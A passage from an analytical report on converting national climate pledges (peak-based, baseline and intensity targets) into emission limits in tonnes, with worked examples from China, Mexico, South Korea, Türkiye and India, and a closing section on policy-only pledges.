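| Assumed peak (billion tonnes) | Target with a 7% cut | Target with a 10% cut |
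|---|---|---|
| 14.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| 14.5 (2% higher) | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| 15.3 (7.5% higher) | 14.2 | 13.7 |

In the last row, a 7 per cent cut only brings emissions back to 14.2 billion tonnes, so China could meet the weaker end of its pledge without going below that level.

A rise that large now looks unlikely. CGS finds that China's CO2 emissions have been below their 2024 level for more than a year, and concludes that total emissions have levelled off. On its assumptions, the pledge amounts to a cut of 6 to 10 per cent from 2024. Climate Action Tracker's December 2025 estimate, which leaves out land use, was almost the same at 5 to 10 per cent.

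The analysts agree less on tonnes. In that assessment, Climate Action Tracker put China's target at 13.7 billion tonnes excluding land use, which it derived from another part of the pledge, the promise to get over 30 per cent of energy from non-fossil sources. It has since raised the figure to 14.4 billion, although the pledge did not change. The revision of 0.7 billion tonnes is larger than the difference between a 7 and a 10 per cent cut, which is about 0.4 billion.

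Setting a target relative to a future peak, rather than a past base year, also gives a country an incentive to emit more before the peak, because each tonne that raises the peak raises the 2035 limit by 0.90 to 0.93 tonnes. The recent plateau in China's emissions gives no sign that it is using this to loosen its target, and Climate Action Tracker notes that China has tended to set targets it can exceed. Still, China's official goal is only for CO2 emissions to peak before 2030. If they peaked in 2029 and the inventory for that year took about two years to appear, as the EU's does, other governments would not have a firm figure for the target until about 2031.

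## Converting baseline targets, and how forecasts get inflated or revised

Converting a baseline target takes the same multiplication as converting an absolute target, but starts from a forecast instead of a past year's emissions. A country that expects to emit 200 million tonnes in 2035 without new policy, and pledges to stay 30 per cent below that, has a limit of 140 million. An expert can check a past year's emissions against fuel sales and other records, but nobody can check the 200 million forecast, even after 2035, because the country will have adopted climate policies by then and the forecast describes what would have happened without them. *Accounting for Nationally Determined Contributions* (Blank, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with solar panels. A government that promotes solar power can count the panels people install, but it can't know how many they would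 have installed anyway.

### How governments build a forecast

Modellers start with the main causes of rising emissions, such as economic growth, population and fuel prices, and project each to the target year. For its 2015 forecast, the South Korean government assumed annual growth of 3.08 per cent in GDP, 0.23 per cent in population, 1.04 per cent in the number of households and 1.28 per cent in the oil price, according to Lee and Choi's *Not Good Enough* (2015). From these and some assumptions about industry, it forecast emissions of 850.6 million tonnes in 2030, 24 per cent above their 2012 level.

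For Mexico's 2020 pledge, government experts projected each activity separately, from energy use to livestock, and multiplied the results by the IPCC's emission factors (Government of Mexico, 2022, English version). They extended past growth rates for some activities and used expected production or demand for others, and their sources included reports from industry associations. The forecast total rose from 709 million tonnes in 2013 to 991 million in 2030, with industry's emissions growing by 60 per cent.

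The modellers also have to decide which existing policies to include in the forecast. Blank and colleagues suggest including the effects of policies adopted before a cut-off date and counting later policies as effort towards the target. A government can also split a single policy, for example by including the first 100,000 solar panels in the forecast and counting only further panels as effort.

Mexico's forecast leaves out all climate policy, and every measure since 2013 counts towards the target, although Mexico first made the pledge in 2015. The official forecast for 2030 was then 973 million tonnes, and the target was 22 per cent lower, a cut of 214 million. *The Mexican INDC*, an analysis of that first pledge by the French think tank IDDRI, cites projections of more than 800 million tonnes in 2030 under the policies of the time. IDDRI concluded that Mexico needed further measures, but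 on those projections, existing policies might already have delivered up to four-fifths of the cut.

### Why a high forecast pays

If a country pledges to cut emissions to 22 per cent below its forecast, each extra tonne in the forecast raises its limit by 0.78 tonnes. A higher forecast also makes the same limit look like a larger cut. A limit of 640 million tonnes is a 20 per cent cut from a forecast of 800 million, but a 42 per cent cut from a forecast of 1,100 million.

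Companies also gain from a higher forecast if the government uses it to decide how much they may emit. South Korea launched an emissions trading scheme in January 2015. Lee and Choi report that businesses urged the government to publish the recalculated forecast it had promised. The new forecast for 2020 was 782.5 million tonnes, 6.4 million above the earlier one.

Forecasts can be too high without any intention to mislead. Governments tend to plan for the growth they hope to achieve, and a finance minister has little reason to publish a lower figure for the sake of climate accounting. In 2019 Climate Action Tracker calculated that Mexico's first forecast implied GDP growth of 3.5 to 3.9 per cent a year. Other projections, including one from Mexico's own energy ministry, ranged from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent. After 17 years, growth at the middle of the first range would make the economy about 14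 per cent larger than growth at the middle of the second. Climate Action Tracker considered the official growth rate too high and adjusted the emissions forecast before using it.

### Fixed and recalculated baselines

Blank and colleagues advise governments to say whether they will update the forecast later. A government with a fixed baseline calculates the forecast once and keeps it. A government can instead recalculate it when the actual figures, such as those for GDP and population, are known.

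The choice matters when growth differs from the forecast. Suppose a country emits 1,000 million tonnes today, expects GDP to grow by 5 per cent a year for ten years, and pledges to keep its emissions 20 per cent below forecast. For simplicity, its emissions without new policy grow as fast as GDP. All figures are in million tonnes.

| Actual GDP growth per year | Emissions without new policy | Limit with a fixed baseline | Cut needed | Limit with a recalculated baseline | Cut needed |
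|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,344 | 1,303 | 41 | 1,075 | 269 |
| 5% | 1,629 | 1,303 | 326 | 1,303 | 326 |
| 7% | 1,967 | 1,303 | 664 | 1,574 | 393 |

With a fixed baseline, other countries know the limit in tonnes from the start, so the pledge works much like an absolute target. But if the economy grows slowly, the government can meet the target with little effort. Recalculating the baseline keeps the required cut at 20 per cent whatever happens to the economy, and removes the reward for an optimistic growth forecast. However, nobody then knows the limit until the target year is over.

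A government may also present a forecast as fixed and later replace it without having said in advance what would justify the change. Mexico did this in 2020.

### Mexico's 2020 update

On 30 December 2020, Mexico kept its unconditional target of 22 per cent below forecast emissions in 2030 but raised the forecast from 973 to 991 million tonnes. The limit rose accordingly:

- 973 × (1 − 0.22) = 759 million tonnes
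- 991 × (1 − 0.22) = 773 million tonnes

The difference is 14 million tonnes, or just under 2 per cent of the limit. But Mexico's own tonnages don't quite match its percentages. The first pledge gave the limit as 762 million tonnes. The update gives the cut as about 210 million, although 22 per cent of 991 million is 218 million. Based on these tonnages, the new limit would be 781 million, which is 19 million higher than the first.

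Forests add to the uncertainty. In its first pledge, Mexico expected its land-use sector to go from emitting 32 million tonnes to absorbing 14 million as part of the 22 per cent cut. The update has no such figure. Climate Action Tracker's *Climate Target Update Tracker* assumes the same absorption as before and finds that the limit for all other sectors rose from 763 to 774 million tonnes. That increase lowered its rating of the target from "Insufficient" to "Highly insufficient". If forests contributed the same percentage as in the first pledge, the limit for the other sectors would not have changed.

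The new forecast also has a reasonable defence. Mexico had revised its inventory, raising its estimate of 2013 emissions from about 670 to 709 million tonnes. The old forecast had emissions growing by about 45 per cent between 2013 and 2030, while the new one has them growing by 40 per cent. The old limit allowed a rise of about 13 per cent from 2013 emissions, and the new one allows 9 per cent. So the target became looser in tonnes but slightly tighter relative to the revised starting point. Whether this counts as backsliding depends on what Mexico had promised. If it promised a level of emissions, the limit should not have moved, but if it promised an effort relative to its own growth, some increase was legitimate.

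Greenpeace took the first view and sued the government in March 2021. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others*, it argued that the update broke the principle that governments may not go back on human rights protections. It objected to the extra 14 million tonnes and to the loss of two earlier commitments: a peak in emissions by 2026 and a 50 per cent cut by 2050.

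A district judge ruled against Greenpeace in July 2021. That September an appeal court, unaware of that ruling, suspended the 2020 pledge as regressive and temporarily reinstated the 2015 commitments. Climate Action Tracker pointed out that the court did not order the government to write new targets. In December 2022 the same court heard the full appeal and dismissed the case. It found that Greenpeace had not proved that the pledge was regressive, or that Mexico could emit up to 14 million tonnes more.

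By then the dispute had lost most of its practical importance, because Mexico had filed another update in November 2022. Enerdata, an energy consultancy, reports that the update raised the unconditional cut to 35 per cent and kept the forecast of 991 million tonnes, so the limit is now 644 million. The higher forecast still raises the limit, since a 35 per cent cut from 973 million would have given 632 million.

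### South Korea's forecasts and what followed

A country can pledge a larger percentage cut and still allow itself more emissions, as South Korea did. Its 2020 target was 30 per cent below a forecast of 776.1 million tonnes, which allowed 543 million. In June 2015 it pledged a 37 per cent cut for 2030 from a new forecast of 850.6 million, which allowed 536 million. But it planned to buy 11.3 percentage points of that cut abroad, so emissions within South Korea could reach 632 million tonnes, 89 million more than the 2020 target allowed. Lee and Choi argue that this broke the principle that each pledge should go beyond the last.

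In December 2020 the Republic of Korea's government stopped measuring its target against a forecast and pledged to cut emissions by 24.4 per cent from their 2017 level of 709.1 million tonnes. Its *Submission under the Paris Agreement* (2020) calls the new form "more predictable and transparent". The limit hardly changed, because the new target also works out to 536 million tonnes.

South Korea's annual emissions forecasts for the years up to 2020 can now be compared with its actual emissions. The forecasts come from Lee and Choi. The actual figures come from the Republic of Korea for 2017 and from Shin, in *Carbon Pricing*, for 2019 and 2020.

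| Year | Forecast (million tonnes) | Actual emissions (million tonnes) | Actual below forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 733 | 709 | 3% |
| 2019 | 761 | 701 | 8% |
| 2020 | 776 | 656 | 15% |

The gap measures forecast error only imperfectly, because the government was running its trading scheme and other climate policies throughout these years, and the pandemic reduced emissions in 2020. The gap was modest before the pandemic, so there is little sign that the forecast was badly inflated. South Korea still missed its 2020 target by 113 million tonnes.

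### Türkiye's pledge for 2035

Türkiye pledged in November 2025 to limit its 2035 emissions to 643 million tonnes, 466 million below its forecast (Directorate of Climate Change, *Türkiye Submits Its Second Nationally Determined Contribution to the United Nations*, 2025). These numbers imply a forecast of 1,109 million tonnes.

To reach that forecast without new policy, Türkiye's emissions would have to grow by 5.3 per cent a year for 17 years from their 2018 level, which Enerdata's *Türkiye's NDC aims to cut GHG emissions by 466 MtCO2eq by 2035* puts at a net 458.8 million tonnes. CGS (2026) calculates that the 643 million limit is 31 per cent above 2023 emissions, which implies that Türkiye emitted about 490 million tonnes in 2023 and that its emissions had grown by about 1.4 per cent a year since 2018. Climate Action Tracker considers the forecast unrealistically high and notes that Türkiye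 has given no information on how it was made.

An independent projection also suggests that Türkiye's official forecast is too high. Climate Analytics' *What is Türkiye's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?* projects emissions of 551 to 641 million tonnes in 2035 under current policies. The official forecast is 1.7 to 2 times as high, even though it subtracts the carbon that Turkish forests absorb and the projection does not. Some of the gap reflects the effect of climate policies, which the projection includes and the forecast leaves out. But policy is unlikely to explain all of it, because the projection already has emissions rising well above their 2015 level. Climate Analytics concludes that the target would not cut emissions below what current policies would achieve.

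Türkiye has revised its emissions forecast downwards. Climate Action Tracker found that the country's forecast for 2030, made in 2015, assumed much faster growth than has occurred. The Directorate of Climate Change's transparency report gives that forecast as 1,215 million tonnes, with a target of 41 per cent below it and a limit of 695 million. (These numbers are inconsistent, since a limit of 695 million and a 41 per cent cut imply a forecast of 1,178 million.) On either figure, the government now expects lower emissions in 2035 than it once expected in 2030. The 2035 limit is also 52 million tonnes lower than the 2030 limit, while the percentage cut has barely changed.

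### The limits of independent checks

Independent projections can expose an inflated forecast, but they sometimes disagree with each other. The UN Environment Programme's *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015) compared national pledges for 2020 with projected emissions under existing policies. Brazil's baseline pledge allowed 2,070 million tonnes. One research group projected 1,470 to 1,520 million, so Brazil could have exceeded that projection by more than a third and still kept its pledge. Climate Action Tracker projected 1,750 to 2,075 million, a range whose upper end is slightly above the pledge. A government with an inflated forecast could cite the higher estimate to claim that its target was demanding.

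Agreement between analysts can also mislead. The same report notes that the studies of Mexico's 2030 target all gave the same emissions level because they all used the government's figure.

### Would the Katowice rules have stopped Mexico?

Under paragraph 2 of Annex II to the UNFCCC decision adopted at Katowice, a Party must "strive to avoid overestimating or underestimating" the projected emissions it uses for accounting. Any technical change to a forecast should reflect a change in the inventory or an improvement in accuracy, and the Party must report every such change openly.

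These rules did not bind Mexico in 2020 because it was still updating its first NDC. If they had applied, their effect would probably have been small.

Under the rule against overestimating, critics would have had good grounds to question Mexico's growth assumptions. But a Party only has to "strive" to avoid overestimating, and a government can usually find an economist to support an optimistic growth forecast. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without policy, so even later data can't prove that a baseline was too high.

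The limit on technical changes looks stricter, but Mexico could probably have satisfied it. Its inventory had changed, and the forecast had risen by less than the estimate for 2013. The reporting rules even require Parties to update their baseline information when they recalculate their inventories, as Blank and colleagues explain. Mexico could also have argued that the limit did not apply. Paragraph 2 concerns consistency between communicating a pledge and carrying it out, so a government that files a new pledge with a new forecast can claim to be starting afresh. The relevant check would then be the treaty's general requirement that each NDC go further than the last, which Climate Action Tracker believes Mexico broke.

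The duty to report changes would have helped most. In the part of the update that follows the Katowice form, Mexico lists the new forecast by sector but does not include the old one for comparison. It does not say when it might revise its reference values, only that later reports will describe improvements to the inventory and the baseline. A table of old and new values, with the reason for each difference, would have shown how much of the 18 million tonnes came from better statistics and how much from new assumptions. Greenpeace might then have had the evidence the court found lacking, or might have seen that its case was weak.

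The rules don't require a government to adjust its percentage cut when it raises its forecast. Mexico could have held its limit at 759 million tonnes by raising the cut from 22 to 23.4 per cent. Requiring this would have kept the limit from rising, whatever the reason for the new forecast, but it would also have made Mexico promise a larger percentage cut because of an error in its old inventory.

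Türkiye's pledge for 2035 is a better test because it is a second NDC, so the rules now apply, including the Annex I duty to explain the baseline. According to Enerdata, Türkiye will give further details of its method, such as the breakdown by sector, in later transparency reports. Other governments therefore received the target before they could judge the forecast behind it, which the information rules were meant to prevent.

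### The case for baseline targets

The main argument for baseline targets, despite these weaknesses, is that poor countries need to use more energy. A government that is still connecting villages to the grid can't sensibly promise to emit less than it did in 2010, but it can promise to emit less than it would have done by burning coal. The treaty allows for this, since it only encourages developing countries to move towards economy-wide targets over time. Nigeria recently did so by switching to an absolute target, according to IEA (2026).

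A country that needs room to grow does not have to base its target on a forecast, however. It can set an absolute limit above its current emissions, as Türkiye did with its limit of 643 million tonnes. Uncertainty about growth is a better reason to use a forecast, but it supports only a baseline that the government recalculates by a rule it has announced in advance. A country whose economy might grow by 3 or by 7 per cent a year takes a real risk if it accepts a limit in tonnes, and a fixed baseline carries the same risk.

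A lack of reliable historical data is a weaker reason for using a baseline target than it first appears. A country without a reliable inventory for 1990 or 2005 cannot pledge a cut from those years, but its forecast still has to start from a recent estimate of emissions. Any error in that estimate carries over into the forecast, and errors about GDP and fuel prices add to it. The stronger argument for baseline targets is that building a forecast is useful in itself, because officials have to find out where emissions come from, sector by sector, and which policies would reduce them.

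A government can keep these benefits and avoid most of the problems by publishing the forecast and its assumptions, stating the limit in tonnes, and promising not to raise the limit if the forecast changes. It would lose the ability to loosen its target quietly, and some protection against unexpectedly fast growth. A country that needs that protection could instead announce in advance the growth rate above which it would recalculate the limit, so that others could still work out the new one.

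## Converting intensity targets: India, China and the unknown path of GDP

With an intensity target, a government doesn't have to forecast its emissions at all. It pledges to cut its emissions per unit of GDP, and its limit in tonnes then moves with the economy. The conversion uses an identity:

emissions = emissions intensity × GDP

The pledge fixes only emissions per unit of GDP. Suppose a country emits 200 million tonnes with a GDP of $400 billion, or 0.5 kilograms per dollar, and promises to halve that ratio. If its GDP doubles by the target year, it may still emit 200 million tonnes, and if its GDP triples, it may emit 300 million. The pledge requires total emissions to fall only if the promised cut in intensity more than offsets economic growth.

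### India's target for 2035

In April 2026 India pledged to cut its emissions intensity to 47 per cent below the 2005 level by 2035, alongside targets for power capacity and forests. Its earlier pledge was 45 per cent by 2030. By 2020 it had already achieved 36 per cent, and its emissions that year were 2,959 million tonnes without land use, according to The Navhind Times' *India cut GDP emission intensity by 36% during 2005-2020*. If the 2005 intensity is 1, India was at 0.64 in 2020 and has to reach 0.53 by 2035:

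0.53 ÷ 0.64 = 0.83

Each unit of GDP may therefore cause 83 per cent of the emissions it caused in 2020, but total emissions also depend on how much GDP grows over the fifteen years.

| Average GDP growth, 2020 to 2035 | GDP in 2035 (2020 = 1) | Emissions allowed (2020 = 1) | Emissions allowed (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.08 | 1.72 | 5,090 |
| 6% | 2.40 | 1.98 | 5,870 |
| 7% | 2.76 | 2.28 | 6,760 |

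Growth affects the limit much more than the recent tightening of the pledge does. At 6 per cent growth, moving from a 45 to a 47 per cent cut lowers the 2035 limit by about 220 million tonnes, while one extra percentage point of growth raises it by almost 900 million. To meet the target, India's intensity now has to fall by only 1.2 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 2.9 per cent a year it achieved between 2005 and 2020.

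The pandemic makes 2020 an awkward starting point. India's emissions that year, including land use, were almost 8 per cent lower than in 2019. GDP fell too, so the intensity figure is probably less distorted than the emissions figure. But the rebound raises any growth rate averaged from 2020, and the low starting level makes the later rise look larger. If emissions without land use fell by the same 8 per cent, the middle row of the table would show a rise of about 83 per cent from 2019, instead of 98 per cent from 2020.

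Climate Action Tracker's *India* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating directly from 2005. It divides 2005 emissions by 2005 GDP, reduces the result by 47 per cent and multiplies by projected GDP in 2035. The GDP figures come from the Reserve Bank of India up to 2024 and follow International Monetary Fund (IMF) growth rates after that. It leaves out land use because India has a separate forest target.

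Using this method, Climate Action Tracker calculates a limit of 6.3 billion tonnes in 2035, about 64 per cent above 2023 emissions. That lies between the 6 and 7 per cent rows of the table. The same method gives 4.8 billion tonnes for 2030. The 2035 target is stricter as a percentage, but it allows India to emit 1.5 billion tonnes more than the 2030 target does.

India will probably emit much less than its target allows. Climate Action Tracker expects existing policies to cut intensity by 54 to 60 per cent by 2035, which on its figures means emissions of roughly 4.9 to 5.5 billion tonnes. In an Indian study, the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a think tank in Delhi, and the Alliance for an Energy Efficient Economy projected that the energy sector's intensity would fall by 48 to 57 per cent by 2030. They suggested that India could pledge 55 to 66 per cent for 2035, according to Deccan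 Chronicle's *India Likely to Surpass 2030 Emissions Target*. Their projection covers only energy, so it isn't directly comparable with an economy-wide target, but even its lower end for 2030 is above what India has promised for 2035.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from GDP

On a rough comparison, India's future GDP is a larger unknown than the future of its power stations. Climate Action Tracker's range for India's emissions under current policies is about 0.7 billion tonnes wide in 2035, and reflects two different projections of how the country will generate its electricity. In the table above, the difference between 5 and 7 per cent growth changes the limit by 1.7 billion tonnes. Some of that uncertainty has gone, because growth up to 2025 is known. But over the ten remaining years, an economy growing by 7 per cent a year would still end up 21 per cent larger than one growing by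 5 per cent, which would raise a limit of around 6 billion tonnes by more than a billion.

This comparison is of the emissions the pledge allows, and actual emissions are less sensitive to GDP. If software or finance makes growth faster, India won't burn 21 per cent more coal. CGS finds that if GDP grows by 6.6 per cent a year, the pledge would still let CO2 emissions rise above their 2024 level.

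India could have reduced the uncertainty by publishing its assumptions. Climate Action Tracker notes that the pledge does not name the source of the GDP data, the series used or the growth rate expected up to 2035. Two analysts can therefore convert the pledge into different emissions limits in tonnes without either making a mistake.

### China's target for 2030

China promised to cut its carbon intensity, the CO2 it emits per unit of GDP, by more than 65 per cent between 2005 and 2030. The pledge does not cover methane or other greenhouse gases. China exceeded its earlier targets. It had pledged a cut of 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020 and achieved 48.4 per cent, according to China Daily's *China outperforms its carbon intensity reduction commitment*. Its domestic target for 2015 to 2020 was a cut of 18 per cent, and The Independent's *China cuts ‘carbon intensity’ by almost 20 per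 cent* reported a fall of 18.8 per cent.

Progress then slowed. China's domestic target for 2021 to 2025 was another cut of 18 per cent, but the annual falls in its official statistics added up to only 12.4 per cent. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that the pandemic and trade tensions had made the targets harder to meet. Yet the government reported a fall of 17.7 per cent for the same period in its five-year plan of March 2026.

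*China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) attributes the jump to a change in what the government counts. The old measure covered CO2 from burning fossil fuels and from using them as raw materials, for example in plastics. The new one appears to add CO2 from industrial processes such as cement-making and leave out fuel used as a raw material. This improved the reported figures because cement production fell by 30 per cent over the five years, while the chemical industry grew quickly.

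With the identity, anyone can see what the two figures imply for emissions. China's GDP grew by about 30 per cent between 2020 and 2025:

- old measure: 0.876 × 1.30 = 1.14, a rise of 14 per cent
- new measure: 0.823 × 1.30 = 1.07, a rise of 7 per cent

Myllyvirta puts the rise at 1,430 million tonnes on the old basis and 690 million on the new. He tries to reproduce the new figure from published data on fuel, cement, metals and plastics, but gets 1,070 million. The difference of 380 million tonnes has no clear explanation. He suspects gaps in the monitoring of the chemical industry, whose reported process emissions rose by 13 per cent between 2018 and 2021 while its use of fossil fuels as raw materials rose by 29 per cent.

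Whether China's 2030 pledge still requires a cut in emissions depends largely on which measure is used. The table starts from the official 48.4 per cent fall in carbon intensity by 2020, then applies the change that each measure gives for the following five years. It uses annual GDP growth of 4 to 4.5 per cent for the period to 2030, the range in Enerdata's *China's 15th five-year plan aims to cut carbon intensity by 17%* (2026).

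| Measure used for 2020 to 2025 | Carbon intensity in 2025, compared with 2005 | Further cut needed by 2030 | What this means for CO2 emissions, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (12.4% fall) | 55% lower | 23% | A fall of 4 to 6% |
| New (17.7% fall) | 58% lower | 18% | Between no change and a rise of 3% |

The second row is only approximate because it combines the fall up to 2020, measured on the old basis, with a measure that covers different emissions. The first row agrees with LSE, which also finds that China would have needed a 23 per cent target for 2026 to 2030. The government chose 17 per cent and repeated that figure in a separate climate plan in July 2026, as Carbon Brief reports. With the same GDP growth, a 17 per cent cut would let emissions rise by 1 to 3 per cent.

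### Did China weaken its pledge?

Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* accuses China's leaders of meeting the old target by revising past data instead of increasing their efforts. (Myllyvirta is the centre's lead analyst, so this is not an independent second opinion.)

Three energy specialists disagree in Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They accept that the old measure would have shown a fall of only 13 to 15 per cent, but argue that the new one is more complete because local governments are now accountable for cement, steel and chemical emissions that the domestic target used to leave out. They add that other countries will judge the 2030 pledge by China's national emissions inventory, which a change in domestic statistics can't alter.

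China's own documents support them on the second point, at least so far. The first biennial transparency report of the People's Republic of China uses the old measure of carbon intensity, which is energy-related CO2 per unit of GDP at constant prices and covers both fuel combustion and fuel used as a raw material.

However, if the old measure still applies to the pledge, China is further from meeting it than its domestic figures suggest. Even on the specialists' estimate of 13 to 15 per cent, carbon intensity would have to fall by another 20 to 22 per cent by 2030. The domestic target of 17 per cent might be higher or lower under the old measure, depending on what happens to cement and chemicals. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University believes 17 per cent may be harder to achieve than the earlier 18 per cent, according to Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth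 and climate action*.

China's next transparency report is due by the end of 2026 and should show which definition China will use. China could still switch definitions, because the Katowice rule on consistent definitions does not cover updated first NDCs, such as China's 2030 pledge and the pledge Mexico made in 2020. The specialists and their critics agree that China should publish emissions data sooner and in more detail.

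### Revised GDP and changing prices

A government can also appear to make progress because its statisticians have revised GDP. They do this regularly, for instance when an economic census finds businesses that earlier surveys missed. Suppose a country has cut its intensity by 64 per cent and its target is 65. If a census then adds 3 per cent to GDP in the latest year but does not change the base-year figure, the cut becomes 65 per cent (0.36 ÷ 1.03 = 0.35), and the country meets its target with no change in its emissions.

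These revisions can be large. When India introduced a new GDP series in 2015, its growth rate for 2013–14 rose from 4.7 to 6.9 per cent. That alone lowers emissions intensity for that year by about 2 per cent. More recently, the IMF has raised concerns about how India measures GDP, and Climate Action Tracker lists these concerns as a further source of uncertainty about the 2035 target.

Revisions to past emissions can also change the reported cut, as they did for the EU. China recalculated its 2005 inventory for its transparency report, raising that year's energy emissions from 6,252 to 6,475 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In China Daily's *China cuts carbon emissions per unit of GDP by half from 2005* (2022), an official said carbon intensity fell 50.3 per cent between 2005 and 2021. The transparency report gives 50.9 per cent for the same period. Either new inventory data or revised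 GDP could explain the difference.

Inflation causes a different problem, because GDP in current prices rises when prices rise, even if the country produces nothing more. China's GDP went from 68.9 trillion yuan in 2015 to 101.6 trillion in 2020, an increase of 47 per cent, but with inflation removed the economy grew by only about 32 per cent. Carbon intensity fell by 18.8 per cent over those years in constant prices, but the same emissions would have given a fall of 27 per cent in current prices. An intensity pledge therefore means little unless it specifies constant prices, as China's does.

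Constant-price GDP is measured in the prices of a chosen year, and researchers do not all choose the same one. To compare scenarios for India, the Centre for Policy Research's *Realising India's Emissions Intensity Pledge* (2022) had to use exchange rates and an inflation index to reconcile GDP figures in 2011–12 prices with others in 2019 prices. Changing the price year can change the measured fall in intensity because it changes each industry's weight in GDP. If the price of electronics has fallen relative to that of food, for example, a boom in electronics adds less to GDP in the newer prices. Rescaling every GDP figure by the same factor would have no effect, because the pledge compares one year's intensity with another's.

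### The case for intensity targets

Any limit in tonnes carries the same growth risk as a fixed baseline. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, Russia and Ukraine ended up with large surpluses of emission rights because their heavy industry had collapsed.

An intensity target reduces this risk. Suppose a country emits 1,000 million tonnes today and expects its GDP to grow by 5 per cent a year for ten years. Without new policy, its emissions would grow 0.7 times as fast as its GDP, because services grow faster than heavy industry. The country can promise either to limit emissions to 1,222 million tonnes in year ten or to cut emissions intensity by 25 per cent. The two promises are equivalent if GDP grows as expected.

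| Actual GDP growth per year | Emissions without new policy (million tonnes) | Cut needed under the fixed limit | Cut needed under the intensity target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,231 | 9 | 223 |
| 5% | 1,411 | 189 | 189 |
| 7% | 1,613 | 392 | 138 |

The intensity target keeps the required effort within a much narrower range than the fixed limit does. But it makes the task slightly harder in a slump, when the government is least able to manage it, and easier in a boom. China's experience after 2020 partly fits this pattern, although its growth in those years also relied unusually heavily on energy-intensive industry.

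Intensity targets are also easier for poorer countries to accept politically, because a government can promise to grow more cleanly without being accused of agreeing to stay poor. India might not have accepted any economy-wide target in 2015 if the only choice had been a limit on total emissions.

### No ceiling and little new effort

Warming, however, depends on total emissions rather than emissions per unit of GDP. Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* to China's five-year plan objects that intensity targets let emissions rise, and describes a move to absolute cuts as good practice. An intensity target also shifts the risk of fast growth from the country to everyone else. If India's economy grows by 7 rather than 5 per cent a year, other countries would have to cut another 1.7 billion tonnes to keep the world total the same.

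In principle, fast growth makes a country richer and better able to tighten its pledge, which the Paris Agreement requires it to do every five years. But after five more years of growth, India raised its target by only two percentage points in its latest pledge, to a level that its existing policies already exceed.

That target is weak because of the number India chose, not because it is an intensity target. On Climate Action Tracker's growth assumptions, a cut in intensity of about 68 per cent would hold India's 2035 emissions at their 2023 level. India has reasons for caution, since it can't be sure of cheap finance or of how quickly its grid will absorb solar power, and many governments prefer to promise little and deliver more. Still, an intensity target makes a weak number harder to notice, because readers need a GDP forecast to convert it into emissions.

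A country can also combine intensity and absolute limits. The Center for Global Sustainability's *China’s Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (2026) describes China's move from domestic controls on energy use to controls on both carbon intensity and total emissions. Under a 2024 government work plan, intensity remains the main control until 2030, and a limit on total emissions supplements it. China's pledge for 2035 already sets an absolute emissions target.

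India could take a smaller step by keeping its intensity target and adding an emissions ceiling that applies only if economic growth is exceptionally fast. A ceiling of 6.8 billion tonnes, for example, would take effect only if growth since 2020 averaged more than about 7 per cent a year. That is far above what India is likely to emit, but India would at least have promised other governments a limit in tonnes.

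## Assessing policy-only and non-greenhouse-gas pledges

India's pledge for 2035 also contains one target for power capacity and one for forests, which analysts cannot convert into tonnes of emissions with a GDP forecast. For targets like these, they have to estimate how the promised action will change emissions compared with what would have happened without it.

A climate pledge may be policy-only or set a non-greenhouse-gas target. Nepal's first pledge, of 2016, was close to policy-only. It included an electric railway network by 2040, better monitoring of air pollution and a few numerical goals, but no target for national emissions. A government may also claim "mitigation co-benefits", the treaty's term for emission cuts that are by-products of adapting to climate change or diversifying its economy. For example, mangroves planted to protect a coast from storms also store carbon.

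Most governments use policy and non-greenhouse-gas pledges to support a national emissions target. According to the UNFCCC's *Additional information on domestic mitigation measures*, 98 per cent of the 64 Parties in the 2025 synthesis listed domestic measures, and 87 per cent gave at least one numerical target for a sector such as energy or transport. An analyst who already has the national target in tonnes can mostly ignore these measures. They are harder to assess when they are the whole pledge, or when a government presents them as additional to its emissions target.

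### Who may use them

Article 4.6 of the Paris Agreement allows the least developed countries and small island developing states to submit "strategies, plans and actions" for low-emission development. The UN lists around 40 countries in each group, with some overlap. Egypt is in neither group but filed a policy-only pledge in 2015. This broke no rule, because Article 4.4 only encourages other developing countries to move towards economy-wide targets over time. Article 4.6 therefore mainly protects the poorest and smallest states from pressure to do more, and doesn't prevent other developing countries from filing policy-only pledges.

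Under Article 4.7, co-benefits can count towards any Party's pledge. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) found that 46 per cent of Parties gave information on co-benefits, mostly in combination with other targets, and the UNFCCC found in 2025 that a growing number of pledges mentioned them. Neither article deals with targets in other units, which governments use under their general freedom to choose the form of a pledge.

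### Estimating the effect of one action

Suppose a government promises to promote electric cars. An analyst first has to establish details such as whether hybrids count and by when the cars should be on the road. If the government specifies 200,000 battery cars in use in 2035, the obvious indicator is the number of battery cars in the vehicle register. The distance people drive in them would be a better guide to emissions, but few countries record it.

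The analyst then estimates how much the switch to electric cars would cut emissions. In this invented example, a petrol car emits 2 tonnes of CO2 a year, and generating the electricity to charge an electric car emits 1 tonne, so each petrol car replaced saves 1 tonne a year.

| Step | Calculation | Saving in 2035 (tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the petrol that drivers no longer burn | 200,000 × 2 | 400,000 |
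| Subtract the emissions from charging | 200,000 × (2 − 1) | 200,000 |
| Leave out 80,000 cars that people would have bought anyway | 120,000 × (2 − 1) | 120,000 |
| Remove the overlap with a fuel-economy standard that cuts a petrol car's emissions to 1.6 tonnes | 120,000 × (1.6 − 1) | 72,000 |

The last step is necessary because the estimate for the fuel-economy standard already includes a saving of 0.4 tonnes for each of those 120,000 drivers. Without this step, the analyst would count 48,000 tonnes twice.

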